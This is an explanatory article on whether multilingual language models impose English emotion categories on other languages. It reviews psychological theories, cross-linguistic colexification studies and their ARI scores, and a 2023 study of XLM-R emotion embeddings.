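# Do multilingual language models impose English emotion categories on speakers of other languages?

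## What emotion categories are, and what it would mean for a model to impose them

An emotion category is the range of feelings and situations that speakers of a language group under one emotion word. Languages draw these categories differently. For example, bilingual dictionaries translate English "frustrated" as Spanish "frustrado", but English speakers use "frustrated" for a feeling close to anger, while the Spanish word is closer to discouragement. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from English text but answer people in dozens of other languages. They may keep such differences, or they may impose English categories by using other languages' emotion words as if they meant the same as their English translations. Researchers who have tested this disagree about which happens.

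The evidence for the human half of the example is fairly solid. In *The meaning of ‘frustration’ across languages*, Soriano and Ogarkova (2025) had 36 English speakers and 83 Spanish speakers rate words from the anger family on 95 features: how likely someone with the feeling is to speak loudly, feel weak, want to withdraw, and so on. The average ratings give each word a profile, and the correlation between two profiles shows how alike the words are (1 is a perfect match, 0 no relation). English "frustration" correlated at 0.75 with "angry" and 0.83 with "annoyed". Spanish "frustración" correlated at only 0.27 with "ira" and 0.42 with "rabia", the typical Spanish anger words. The Spanish word, like its French and German counterparts, was associated with feeling weak, a slumped posture and a lowered head, while the English word was grouped with words that suggest loud, fast speech and a raised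 chin.

Soriano and Ogarkova think all of these words originally meant a blocked goal, and that the English word later gained the sense that the person can do something about it. That sense tends to turn a setback into anger. The words in the other languages don't specify whether the person can do anything, so they can also cover sadness or fear. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this history is indirect. They also caution that they measured average meanings, so "frustración" may still be the right translation in a particular sentence.

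Anger is an emotion category, and one person's anger at one unfair grade is an instance of it. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, define a category as any group of instances that share similar features, and they criticize psychologists for confusing categories with instances since William James. A category's boundary is where one emotion word stops applying and another begins. The boundary is often fuzzy, so it can be unclear which word fits a case near it. A boundary in one language can also divide a category in another. In the Korean and English word collection *EVOKE* (2026), for example, Korean "pukkŭrŏpta" covers both "shy" and "shameful".

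Psychologists also describe emotions with two numbers, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how strongly it activates the body). Contentment, for example, is pleasant and low in arousal. Kristen Lindquist, a psychologist whose team compared emotion words across thousands of languages, suggests in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Meaning of Emotion* that all humans share both dimensions. But these dimensions don't separate anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Soriano and Ogarkova point out that anger and fear differ in power, the sense of being able to act. Power also accounts for much of the difference between "frustration" and "frustración", so a test that measures only valence and arousal could miss it.

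### Two theories of what emotion words name

On the basic-emotion view, a small set of emotions belongs to human nature, and words label them. *An argument for basic emotions* (Ekman, 1992) argues that emotions evolved because they helped people deal with fundamental life-tasks, and that innate factors help explain what emotions have in common. *Universal Emotions*, from Ekman's own organisation, the Paul Ekman Group, says that everyone feels seven emotions, whatever their language or culture. The view leaves more room for culture than critics sometimes allow. *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) treats "anger" as the name of a family of related states. These states are preprogrammed and involuntary, but life experience shapes them, and some of the events that trigger them are specific to a culture.

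Constructionists deny that emotion words label a ready-made set of emotions. Barrett and Lida compare emotion categories to the category "food". People eat grasshoppers in some situations and kill them as pests in others, and nothing about the grasshopper itself determines whether it is food or a pest. Instances of anger vary from person to person in the body and the brain. According to Frye and Lindquist, people group these instances as anger using concept knowledge, which they learn largely from those around them. Earlier versions of the theory held that people make emotions by categorising raw pleasant or unpleasant feeling. Barrett and Lida have since abandoned that view and now regard valence and arousal as features that the brain computes while it makes sense of a situation.

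The theories lead to different expectations about translation. If the basic-emotion view is right, most languages should have a word whose central cases match those of "anger", and translation errors should mainly concern which kinds of anger have their own names and what typically provokes them. A missing word would be only weak evidence against this view, since people can have a feeling they do not name. If the constructionists are right, even the central cases may not match. Translations should be most reliable about whether a feeling is good or bad, and less reliable about what kind of bad feeling it is.

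"Frustration" can't settle which view is right, because nobody lists it among the basic emotions. "Anger" is a harder case for the basic-emotion view. De Bruyne (2023), in *The Paradox of Multilingual Emotion Detection*, cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka's finding that "anger" differs in meaning from "gnev", the Russian word dictionaries usually give for it. De Bruyne also notes that Tahitian has no word for sadness, but allows that Tahitians may still have the concept.

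Some recent evidence suggests that emotion categories are more widely shared. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, showed people 2,185 short videos and asked them to pick from 34 emotion categories, in English or Japanese. Reports of many specific categories agreed across the two languages better than ratings of valence and arousal did, which counts against the view that only those two broad dimensions are universal. However, the categories came from earlier English-language work and were translated into Japanese, so the study could not find a Japanese category that English lacks. Only 61 people took the Japanese survey, compared with 1,332 for the English one. *Shared Knowledge About Emotion Among Vietnamese and English Bilingual and Monolingual Speakers* raises another possible explanation for agreement, which is that people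 everywhere sort words in similar ways and this alone makes their emotion vocabularies look alike. It also suggests that cultural differences may be strongest among the finer-grained terms.

The dispute is far from settled. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected an attempt at a truce and called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable". A test of language models does not depend on resolving the dispute, because both sides can accept a measurement of how Spanish speakers use "frustrado", whatever they believe underlies that use.

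### How a model turns a word into numbers

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, which in current models is a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer updates the vector with information from other tokens in the passage, so partway through the layers, the vector for "frustrado" reflects its context as well as the word itself. The model uses the output of the final layer to compute how likely each possible next token is.

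The vector at a given layer is a representation. Researchers call it an embedding when they treat it as a position in a space where distance stands for difference in meaning. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (Ries, Deas and McKeown, 2026) gets one position per emotion word at each layer by averaging the vectors of the word's pieces over up to 20 passages in which people described their own feelings.

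A multilingual model runs every language through the same layers, so what it learns from one language can shape how it handles another. English has the most influence because it supplies more of the web pages, books and articles used for training than any other language. De Bruyne reports that English made up 21% of the training data for mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google that covers about a hundred languages. Developers of newer models often don't disclose the mix of languages, and Ries and colleagues had to infer which languages their three models were strongest in.

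Some training methods deliberately tie other languages to English. *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2023) describes one that teaches a model to map an English sentence and its translation to the same point. This is useful for finding matching documents, but the better the training works, the less the model preserves the difference between "I feel frustrated" and "me siento frustrado."

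The simplest measure of closeness between two words is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of their vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. A few positions in the vector often hold much larger numbers than the rest and can dominate the result, so Ries and colleagues first put all positions on a common scale. They then found "desanimado" (discouraged) among the five nearest neighbours of "frustrado" in all three of their models. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also uses cosine similarity to build a whole emotion vocabulary in English and Chinese, by collecting the ten words closest to each of 26 emotion labels. Because the labels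 are fixed in advance, this method can identify which words are closest to "anger" but cannot test whether "anger" was the right category to start with.

Cosines can't be used to compare vectors from two different models, because the thousandth number in one model's vectors has nothing to do with the thousandth number in the other's. Havaldar and colleagues instead compare distances within each model. In their illustration, the distances from "joy" to four other emotions are 13.05, 9.85, 12.55 and 2.23 in an English-only model, and 28.44, 6.68, 28.48 and 4.25 in a multilingual one. The correlation between the two lists is about 0.83, so the emotions that are far from "joy" in one model are mostly far from it in the other. The multilingual model's space is more spread out, but a difference in overall scale doesn't affect the correlation.

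The same method works for people, which makes it the most useful tool for this subject. *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (2023) reports an experiment in which 61 English speakers rated the similarity of 27 emotion concepts in pairs, 351 in all, on a nine-point scale. Subtracting each score from 10 gives a table of distances between concepts, like the mileage chart in a road atlas. The pattern of distances is that group's similarity structure. A model has one too, and researchers can get it either from the model's vectors or by asking it the same questions.

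A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict something about a word, such as its valence, from the model's vector. If it succeeds on new examples, the vector contained that information. But a probe with enough training can memorise its answers, and then its success reflects its own learning more than the model's. Ries and colleagues therefore used a version that also takes into account how much data the probe needs. Even a good probe does not show whether the model uses the information when it writes.

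### Three claims that people run together

When someone calls a model's emotions "English", they may mean any of these:

1. Languages share one internal space, so that "joy" and Spanish "alegría" have similar vectors.
2. That space has the shape of English categories, so that Spanish emotion words stand to one another as their English translations do.
3. The model's answers follow English-speaking norms about what to feel, what to show and what to do about it.

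A model can represent several languages in one shared space without organizing that space by English categories. "Frustrado" can lie near "desanimado" (discouraged) and "frustrated" near "angry", while "frustrado" and "frustrated" are still much closer to each other than either is to "delighted". Finding that translations cluster together is therefore weak evidence that the model imposes English categories on Spanish. It would be imposing them if it placed "frustrado" beside "enfadado" (angry) because "frustrated" is beside "angry".

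A model can also match a culture's emotion categories but not its norms, or the reverse. It could place "frustrado" among other emotion words exactly as Spanish speakers do and still advise someone in Seville to confront the boss, because so much of the advice it learned from was American. It could also have word vectors that follow English emotion categories and still give sound advice about etiquette in Osaka, learned from English books about Japan. Testing for norms means asking people from the culture to judge the answers, because distances between words don't measure whether advice fits the culture.

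### Why the test needs speakers

Korean speakers' emotion concepts resemble English speakers', so a high correlation between a model's Korean pattern and English speakers' pattern does not by itself show that the model imposes English categories. Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, in *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation*, collected similarity judgments on 57 emotion concepts from native speakers of each language, and the two groups' patterns correlated at 0.72. A model that scored 0.72 against English speakers when working in Korean would resemble them only as much as Korean speakers do.

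Imposition, then, is when a model's pattern for another language's emotion words matches English speakers' pattern more closely than that language's own speakers do. For Korean:

r(model in Korean, English speakers) > r(Korean speakers, English speakers)

Kwon and colleagues found 0.88 on the left-hand side for the two models they tested, well over 0.72. Comparing one model with another cannot establish this, however large the difference, because neither model is evidence of where Korean speakers place the boundaries between emotion categories.

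The inequality favours a finding of imposition unless the correlations are corrected for noise. People disagree with one another, and averages from a modest panel retain some of that noise, which lowers the correlation between any two human groups. Repeated answers from a model usually vary less. In their work on videos, Cowen and colleagues corrected for disagreement among people by dividing each correlation between languages by the highest value that disagreement within each language would allow.

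A test should also include a third language. Suppose a model's Korean pattern is closer than Korean speakers' own pattern to that of English speakers, but also to those of Spanish and Arabic speakers. Then the model has probably flattened Korean into something generic, perhaps little more than a distinction between good and bad feelings, and English has no special part in it. That would still be a loss for Korean users, but more Korean training text might fix it, while less English text would not. Japanese alone would poorly represent non-English languages in a test on Korean, because neighbouring languages often divide up concepts in similar ways. According to *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (2023), Chinese, Japanese and Korean each have one concept for both "mouth" and "entrance", and Western European languages do not.

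None of this helps if the word list is already based on English emotion categories. De Bruyne describes a 19-language emotion detector whose developers merged existing datasets by discarding everything that did not fit anger, fear, joy or sadness, so people imposed the categories before the model was given any data. Psychologists can have good reasons to do something similar. *Cultural fit in emotion versus language* compared Dutch-speaking Belgians with Turkish migrants in Belgium and found that "frustrated" and "calm" grouped with different emotions in the two communities. It dropped both words so that the remaining ratings would be comparable. A test of language models that did the same would lose the words most likely to reveal a difference.

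## How emotion words differ across 2,474 languages

Rating studies like the one on "frustration" need dozens of speakers of each language, so researchers have run them in relatively few languages. But word lists and dictionaries exist for thousands. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts et al., 2019) used such lists to compare 24 emotion concepts across 2,474 languages, more than a third of the world's total.

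Their method relies on colexification, in which one word form expresses two or more concepts. English "funny", for example, can mean "odd" or "humorous". Persian "ænduh" can mean grief or regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a Caucasian language, "dard" can mean grief or anxiety. People often extend a word to a second concept because the two concepts seem alike, so Persian speakers may think of grief as closer to regret, and Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety. Youn and colleagues had already applied the idea to words for the physical world. In dictionaries of 81 languages, they found that the concepts "water" and "sea" were more likely to share a word than "water" and "sun".

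### From shared words to clusters

Jackson and colleagues pooled word lists and translation dictionaries into a database called CLICS, which covered 2,439 concepts. They then built one network of the 24 emotion concepts for all the languages together, and another for each of 20 language families. A family is a group of languages with a common ancestor, such as Indo-European, which includes English, Spanish, Persian and Hindi.

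In these networks, two concepts are linked if a language uses one word for both, and the link is stronger if more languages do so. The team built the networks with a random walk, a procedure that moves repeatedly between concepts along the links, so two concepts can count as related through a third. An algorithm then divided each network into clusters of concepts that share words with one another more than with other concepts.

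The associations differed considerably between language families. Anxiety was close to fear in Tai-Kadai languages, such as Thai and Lao, but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic languages, such as Vietnamese and Khmer. Anger was linked to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in Austronesian languages, such as Tagalog, Malay and Fijian. Surprise was linked to fear in some languages and to happiness in others, according to Scientific American's *Emotional Words Such as “Love” Mean Different Things in Different Languages*.

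"Love" is perhaps the most striking case. *Do Words for Emotions—Like “Happy” or “Fear”—Mean the Same Thing*, the researchers' article for general readers in Behavioral Scientist, reports that Indo-European languages connect it with "want" and "like", while Austronesian languages and the Tacanan languages of South America connect it with "pity" and "grief".

### Scoring the disagreement

To measure how far two families agree overall, the team used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups. It counts the pairs of concepts that both families put in the same cluster, and corrects for the number they would share by chance:

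ARI = (T − E) / (M − E), where E = A × B / N and M = (A + B) / 2

T is the number of pairs that both families put together, A and B are the numbers that each family puts together, and N is the number of possible pairs. E is the overlap expected by chance, and M is the overlap if the two groupings were identical. A score of 1 means identical clusters, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative score means less than chance.

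Suppose one family has the clusters {anger, hate, envy} and {fear, grief}, and another has {anger, hate} and {envy, fear, grief}. Five concepts make ten possible pairs. Each family puts four pairs together: three from its larger cluster and one from its smaller one. Both families join anger with hate and fear with grief, so T is 2. Chance would produce 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6, so:

ARI = (2 − 1.6) / (4 − 1.6) ≈ 0.17

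These two families disagree only about where envy belongs. They agree on six of the ten pairs, joining two and separating four. Two families can therefore have a low ARI and still agree on a fair number of pairs, especially when there are few concepts.

Jackson and colleagues compared all 190 pairs of the 20 language families and found a mean ARI of only 0.09 for emotion. Because a network with few links can artificially lower the score, they also ran a stricter analysis that kept only the pairs whose clusters matched better than chance. Going by the statistics they report, this left 57 pairs, with a mean ARI of 0.22. This low average is better evidence of variation than the 0.09 because it comes from the pairs that agree most clearly.

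The low scores could also have come from the database itself, for instance from the way it labels concepts, so the team repeated the analysis with colour words from the same database. Colour clusters agreed much better, with a mean of 0.35 in the full sample and 0.41 in the stricter one. The gap between colour and emotion remained when the team used equal numbers of concepts for each.

News reports turned this into the claim that emotion words vary three times as much as colour words, and Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021) also put it at "more than three times" in *From Text to Thought*. That figure is hard to interpret. The mean agreement score for colour words is nearly four times that for emotion words in the full sample, but less than twice as high in the stricter one. In both samples the ratio compares agreement, so it doesn't show how many times more emotion words vary.

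### What the families share

Agreement was higher between language families spoken closer together. The correlation between distance and ARI was −0.26 in the full sample and −0.29 in the stricter one. This relationship is weak, as distance accounts for about 7% of the variation in agreement in the full sample (−0.26 squared). The p-values (below 0.001 and 0.03) are probably too low, because each family appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

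Jackson and colleagues take the geographic link as support for the constructionist view that emotion categories are learned socially. This support is modest at best, because neighbours influence each other's vocabulary of every kind, not just emotion words. A basic-emotion theorist can accept that words for emotions spread through trade and conquest while holding that the emotions themselves do not. The psychologist Majid also points out in *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity* that the study does not separate borrowing from common descent. English borrowed "schadenfreude" from German, but English "rue" and German "Reue" (remorse) both come from an older Germanic word.

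The team also looked for what all the language families had in common. They asked 200 people online to rate the emotion concepts from 1 to 10 on six dimensions: valence, arousal, dominance, certainty, sociality, and whether the emotion makes a person approach or avoid things. The same people rated five neutral words, such as "ordinary" and "impartial". A statistical model used the ratings to predict which cluster each emotion concept belonged to, with the neutral words as the baseline. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted the data.

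Removing valence worsened the fit most, by an average of 323.5 points, followed by removing arousal, at 208.8. Removing any other dimension worsened it by no more than 36 points. Valence was the best predictor in 13 of the 19 language families that the team could analyse, and arousal was the best in the other six. Based on this result, Lindquist suggests that all humans share these two dimensions. Pleasant and unpleasant emotions rarely fell into the same cluster, although some Austronesian languages use one word for both love and pity.

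This result may come partly from the study's design. Almost any emotion word is more arousing than a neutral word like "ordinary", and more pleasant or unpleasant, so comparing emotion words with neutral ones favours valence and arousal. The choice of concepts may matter too. *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network* (Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) found that the emotion concepts with the strongest connections to others were "good", "want", "bad" and "love". "Good" and "bad" are hardly emotions, since they can describe anything pleasant or unpleasant.

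Dominance, which resembles what Soriano and Ogarkova call power, accounted for a drop of only 26.2 points. This is consistent with their finding that power separates "frustration" from "frustración", because power helps to explain differences between kinds of anger, and a list of 24 broad concepts can capture few of those differences.

### Missing words

The database's coverage is much less complete than the figure of 2,474 languages suggests. *The cultural evolution of emotion* (Lindquist et al., 2022) reports that only 22% of the languages have a word roughly equivalent to "fear", and 13% have one for "surprise". It adds that both figures are probably too low, because dictionaries of small languages are incomplete. If so, only about 540 languages could have contributed any evidence about fear, and about 320 about surprise.

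A word missing from the data isn't evidence that two concepts have different names. Snee and List (2026), in *Computing Detailed Colexifications with Missing Data Information from the CLICS⁴ Collection*, give an example from Rahung, a small language of northeastern India. The questionnaire that linguists used for Rahung didn't include "scared", "pain" or "blame", so the data can't show whether Rahung speakers use one word for being scared and feeling pain.

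In the ARI, such gaps in the data look the same as disagreement. If a family's word lists contain no shared emotion words, every concept sits alone in its own cluster, so A, T and E are all zero, and the family scores 0 against any family that does have clusters. Jackson and colleagues reduced this problem by using only families whose networks had significant cluster structure, but they did not remove it. In one of their 20 families, the Nuclear Macro-Je languages of Brazil, only one cluster contained more than one emotion concept.

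The database has since improved. Earlier versions recorded only what Tjuka, Forkel and List (2026) call "positive information" in *CLICS⁴ as CLLD Web Application*. They linked two concepts if a language used one word for both, and recorded nothing otherwise. The current version, CLICS⁴, covers 1,730 concepts and lets researchers also count the languages that have two separate words. Snee and List wrote a program that also records whether a word is missing because the questionnaire didn't include the concept or because the entry was left blank for that language.

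Better records still leave gaps. Snee and List say that only a few concepts in CLICS⁴ overlap reliably across many languages, and that nobody has yet worked out how this affects particular samples. The database's developers don't plan to update it again in its present form.

### A rerun with more concepts

In *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024) repeated the comparison of emotion and colour across 1,028 language varieties from 20 families. They expanded the emotion list from 24 concepts to 62, added more colours, and included 36 body parts, such as "hand" and "knee". Forkel and List had also worked on the 2019 study.

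| Mean ARI between families | Emotion | Colour | Body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, all pairs | 0.09 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Jackson and colleagues, stricter sample | 0.22 | 0.41 | not tested |
| Tjuka and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

Agreement for emotion was again low, but agreement for colour fell to the same level. Tjuka and colleagues think the added concepts may have increased variation in the colour clusters.

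The rerun weakens the original study in two ways. It does not support Jackson's claim, quoted in Popular Science's *Emotions may be universal, but they aren’t easy to translate*, that "however universal color is, emotion is significantly less universal". Colour was also the team's main check that their method could find agreement where it existed. If colour words score as low as emotion words, the low scores may be due more to the method than the team believed.

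Body parts can partly serve as the check instead. Their clusters agreed significantly better than the emotion clusters did, so the method doesn't produce low scores for everything. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because linguists have long collected words for hands and feet as basic vocabulary, and Tjuka and colleagues dropped body parts that too few word lists covered. But they found no significant difference in how densely linked the three kinds of network were, which makes it less likely that gaps in the emotion data explain the whole difference in agreement.

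### English labels on other languages' words

Every concept in the networks has an English label. Majid, whose commentary accompanied the study in *Science*, considers this the most basic problem. The method treats "grief" and "regret" as concepts that exist before any language names them, and then identifies the languages that use one word for both. But if a language has one word for everything from green to blue, it seems wrong to credit its speakers with the two concepts "green" and "blue", when they may have a single concept, "grue". Similarly, "ænduh" may have one broad meaning that only looks like two to an English speaker.

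Some linguists prefer to list several meanings for a word, while others look for one general meaning. The choice matters here because the networks can only show different arrangements of the 24 concepts on their list. Majid mentions "awumbuk", the listlessness that Baining people in Papua New Guinea feel for days after overnight guests leave. Awumbuk is not on the list, so the networks can't show that Baining has a category English lacks. Majid thinks fixing this limitation would probably reveal more variation, and does not see it as a reason to doubt the variation already found.

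Labels can also hide the fact that a language uses one word for two concepts. Some questionnaires ask for a word for "arm or hand" as a single item. Earlier versions of CLICS treated this as a third concept, separate from "arm" and "hand", and so missed the shared word in languages where it was most obvious. Tjuka and colleagues explain that CLICS⁴ splits such items. Splitting can't recover the missing meaning if a linguist heard a word that covers both grief and regret and wrote down only "grief".

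A language that uses one word for two concepts may also have separate words for them. Persian has a separate word for regret, "pashimani", although Majid writes that it has no distinct words for grief and regret. English speakers use "funny" to mean both "odd" and "humorous", but they also have those two words and easily tell the meanings apart. A colexification suggests that speakers see a connection between two concepts, but they may still distinguish them.

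Labelling could even explain the geographic result. Majid notes that field linguists tend to specialise in one region and often collect words by asking for translations from a regional common language. If linguists working in the same region follow the same habits, their word lists for neighbouring languages will look alike even where speakers use the words differently.

### Accidents, inheritance and families

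Two concepts can share a word by accident. English uses "bat" for an animal and a piece of sports equipment, but this doesn't mean English speakers find them similar. The term colexification covers both accidental sharing and sharing that reflects a connection between the concepts, and *Partial Colexifications Improve Concept Embeddings* (2025) points out that telling them apart is not trivial. Researchers who work with large databases usually check whether a link recurs across language families. The same accident is unlikely to happen in many unrelated languages, so a link found in several families probably reflects something about the concepts.

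That protection is much weaker in a network for a single family. If an accident happened once in an ancestral language, a hundred descendants may have inherited it, and it would be counted a hundred times in the database. Tjuka and colleagues therefore grouped related word forms and counted each group once. For example, many Austronesian languages use "lima" or "nima" for both "hand" and "five", and these count as one piece of evidence. In preliminary tests, the correction made little difference to the body-part networks. It could affect the emotion networks differently because they are based on less data.

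Even a meaningful link may be out of date, since a word list can preserve a connection that speakers made centuries ago and no longer notice. *Inductive Learning of Concept Embeddings from Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns with Textual Attributes* (2026) argues that colexification networks carry traces of past change, because words typically change meaning by first gaining a second sense alongside the old one.

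William Croft, a linguist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that some of the language families cover many languages over a wide area, so researchers need to look more closely at the underlying cultural factors. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 review that one language can span many cultures and one culture can use several languages.

English, Spanish and Persian are all Indo-European, so the study puts their emotion words in the same network and can't distinguish, for example, English "frustrated" from Spanish "frustrado". None of the 20 families in the 2024 rerun includes Korean or Japanese.

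### Words and feelings

None of this evidence shows directly what people feel. Majid says that the study provides evidence about how people conceptualise emotions through language, and that research on whether such differences change the experience itself has produced conflicting results. The researchers call variation in emotional experience an "intriguing possibility", and their 2021 review describes language as only a rough approximation of experience. In Behavioral Scientist, they suggest testing whether people in the Pacific Islands, whose languages connect love with pity and grief, have more aversive bodily reactions to situations involving love than Americans do.

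This limitation matters less for judging language models than for psychology, because a model has to handle words whatever the answer is. For judging models, it matters more whether colexification tracks meaning as present-day speakers understand it. There is some evidence that it does. Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021) found in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning* that colexification networks carry information about the emotional tone of words.

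Jackson and colleagues also cite research in which distances between word embeddings correlated highly with colexification, and they regard this as validating both methods. That is reasonable for the psychology of language, but it becomes circular when colexification is used to evaluate a model. If we trust colexification because it agrees with embeddings, its agreement with another model's embeddings is not independent evidence that the model is right.

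### Paraphrases and ratings

Anna Wierzbicka's method describes emotions without labels such as "anger" and "grief". She and the linguist Cliff Goddard developed a set of about 65 simple words, including "feel", "want", "think", "good", "bad", "happen" and "because". They hold that every language has an exact equivalent for each. A linguist defines an emotion word by using only words from the set to write a short script of the thoughts that typically go with the feeling.

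The script for English "angry" is roughly "this person did something bad; I don't want this person to do things like this; I want to do something because of this". A script for "frustrated" might be "I wanted something to happen; it did not happen; I want to do something because of this". One for Spanish "frustrado" would leave out the last part, if Soriano and Ogarkova are right that the word doesn't specify whether the person can act. Unlike a dictionary or a correlation, the scripts make it clear where two meanings differ.

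The script for awumbuk is "people were here with me; they are not here now; I feel something bad because of this; I don't want to do anything", and it is no harder to write than one for anger. But scripts depend entirely on the linguist's judgement, so two linguists may write different ones for the same word. The method doesn't measure how far apart two meanings are, which Jackson and colleagues give as a reason for turning to colexification. Critics also doubt that all 65 words have exact equivalents in every language.

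The other method is to ask speakers, as Soriano and Ogarkova did with their 95 features and Kwon and colleagues did with similarity judgments. This shows how people use words now, and it works for two languages in the same family. A feature such as speaking loudly is much less tied to English than a label such as "grief", although researchers still have to choose the features.

Jackson and colleagues fairly object that most cross-cultural studies of emotion compare only two groups, and that the few with more groups have mainly sampled industrialised countries. They also object that the procedure can influence the results. Studies that first trained participants and then made them choose from a fixed list found that people everywhere recognise the same emotions, while studies with fewer constraints found more variation between cultures. Colexification avoids these problems because it uses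 word lists instead of responses from participants in psychology experiments.

### Using the networks to judge a model

Ries and colleagues describe the colexification networks as a ground truth for each language family and use them to grade models, but the evidence supports a weaker claim about the networks.

Both the original study and the rerun found low agreement between language families on emotion, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model is right because its emotion words line up neatly across languages. If Vietnamese, Tagalog and English emotion words have identical neighbours in a model, that needs an explanation.

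An individual link can also serve as a test item once speakers have confirmed it. If a language uses one word for love and pity, a model should understand that word in a sentence about a suffering stranger as well as in one about a spouse. A model that knows only the first dictionary translation will fail on one of them. But if the database has no link between two concepts, a model that places them close together has not necessarily made a mistake, because some language may use one word for both without any linguist having recorded it.

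The low average isn't a good target for a model either, because random clusters would also score about 0. A model whose Thai and Khmer emotion words disagree as much as the two language families do could be bad at both languages. The model's words have to differ in the same way that speakers' do, with anxiety near fear in Thai and near grief in Khmer, if speakers of those languages follow the pattern of their families.

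Valence and arousal are a poor test of whether a model imposes English emotion categories. Every language family, including English's, seems to distinguish emotions by them, so a model that had copied its English categories into every other language would pass.

The networks also can't replace speakers in a test of whether models impose English emotion categories. They have no separate figure for Spanish, and the rerun has none for Korean. Swahili is covered only by an average for its family, Atlantic-Congo, which has more than a hundred language varieties in the same data.

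## The 2023 study that found English-centred emotion embeddings

Havaldar and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared how language models handle emotion in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They concluded in 2023 that multilingual models anchor other languages' emotion words to English, and that chatbots' answers reflect Western norms even when people write to them in another language. They presented the study at a workshop in Toronto, where De Bruyne made the related argument that multilingual models may be the wrong way to extend emotion detection to smaller languages. The study has influenced later research, including experiments that Ries and colleagues describe as a larger version of work Havaldar's team began.

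The study used models that are now old. Its embeddings came from XLM-RoBERTa, or XLM-R, a model for 100 languages that Facebook released in 2019. XLM-R learned by predicting hidden words in web text, and it can't hold a conversation. It has 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the models that Ries and colleagues tested have 8 to 12 billion. For generated text, Havaldar's team used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. We can learn little about current chatbots from the results, but the method is still worth understanding because newer studies can have the same problems.

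### From "I feel joy" to a correlation

The team started with 271 English emotion words and put each into two short sentences, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful", because a word on its own can have several meanings. They averaged the embeddings of the two sentences to get one position for each word. They machine-translated the sentences into the other languages, so the Spanish position for joy is the average of "siento alegría" and "soy alegre". Native speakers checked some of the translations and found them good enough.

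The researchers then correlated each emotion's distances to the others with the corresponding distances in a second model or language. The final score is the average correlation over all 271 emotions.

The paper illustrates the comparison between English and Spanish with four distances:

| Distance from joy to | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| anger | 13.05 | 0.39 |
| elation | 9.85 | 0.41 |
| sadness | 12.55 | 0.37 |
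| happiness | 2.23 | 0.35 |

The English distances average 9.42 and the Spanish ones 0.38. Subtracting these averages leaves 3.63, 0.43, 3.13 and −7.19 for English, and 0.01, 0.03, −0.01 and −0.03 for Spanish. The correlation is then:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 0.234 / √(74.85 × 0.002) ≈ 0.60

The Spanish distances are odd, even though a correlation of 0.60 suggests fair agreement. They are nearly identical, and elation is further from joy than anger is. Correlation ignores scale, so these small Spanish differences count as much as the large English ones. If the Spanish distance from joy to elation were 0.37 instead of 0.41, the correlation would rise to 0.88. A single distance matters much less with 271 emotions, but if most of a model's distances are this close together, its scores could still be largely noise.

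### The results

For each language, the team tested a popular model of the same general type as XLM-R but trained only on that language. They also tested a version of XLM-R that its developers had deliberately aligned with English.

| Average correlation over 271 emotions | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-language model with XLM-R | 0.758 | 0.318 | 0.378 | 0.332 |
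| English with this language, in one-language models | – | 0.222 | 0.213 | 0.055 |
| English with this language, in XLM-R | – | 0.628 | 0.437 | 0.485 |
| XLM-R with its aligned version | 0.483 | 0.280 | 0.102 | 0.332 |

English emotion words have much the same arrangement in XLM-R as in a model trained only on English, but the other languages' words are arranged differently in XLM-R than in their own one-language models. The English and Japanese arrangements have almost nothing in common in the one-language models, but they correlate at 0.485 in XLM-R. Havaldar and colleagues take this to mean that training on many languages at once makes the other languages' arrangements more like the English one.

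Individual emotions vary a lot around these averages. For English and Chinese in XLM-R, the standard deviation is 0.35 around a mean of 0.437, so some emotions match closely and others hardly at all. The researchers looked for emotions that matched consistently better or worse across languages and found no clear pattern.

### Alignment as the proposed cause

Havaldar and colleagues blame alignment, which gives sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings across languages. They think some of this alignment is implicit, meaning that nobody designed it. Wikipedia covers the same topics in many languages, and they argue that training on its articles leads a model to represent matching passages alike. Alignment is explicit when developers train a model to match translations.

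The Wikipedia explanation doesn't fit XLM-R very well. Its developers trained it on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, instead of the Wikipedia text that earlier multilingual models used (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*). A web crawl can contain Wikipedia pages, but they would be mixed with other pages. The developers also decided against a training method that uses translated sentence pairs.

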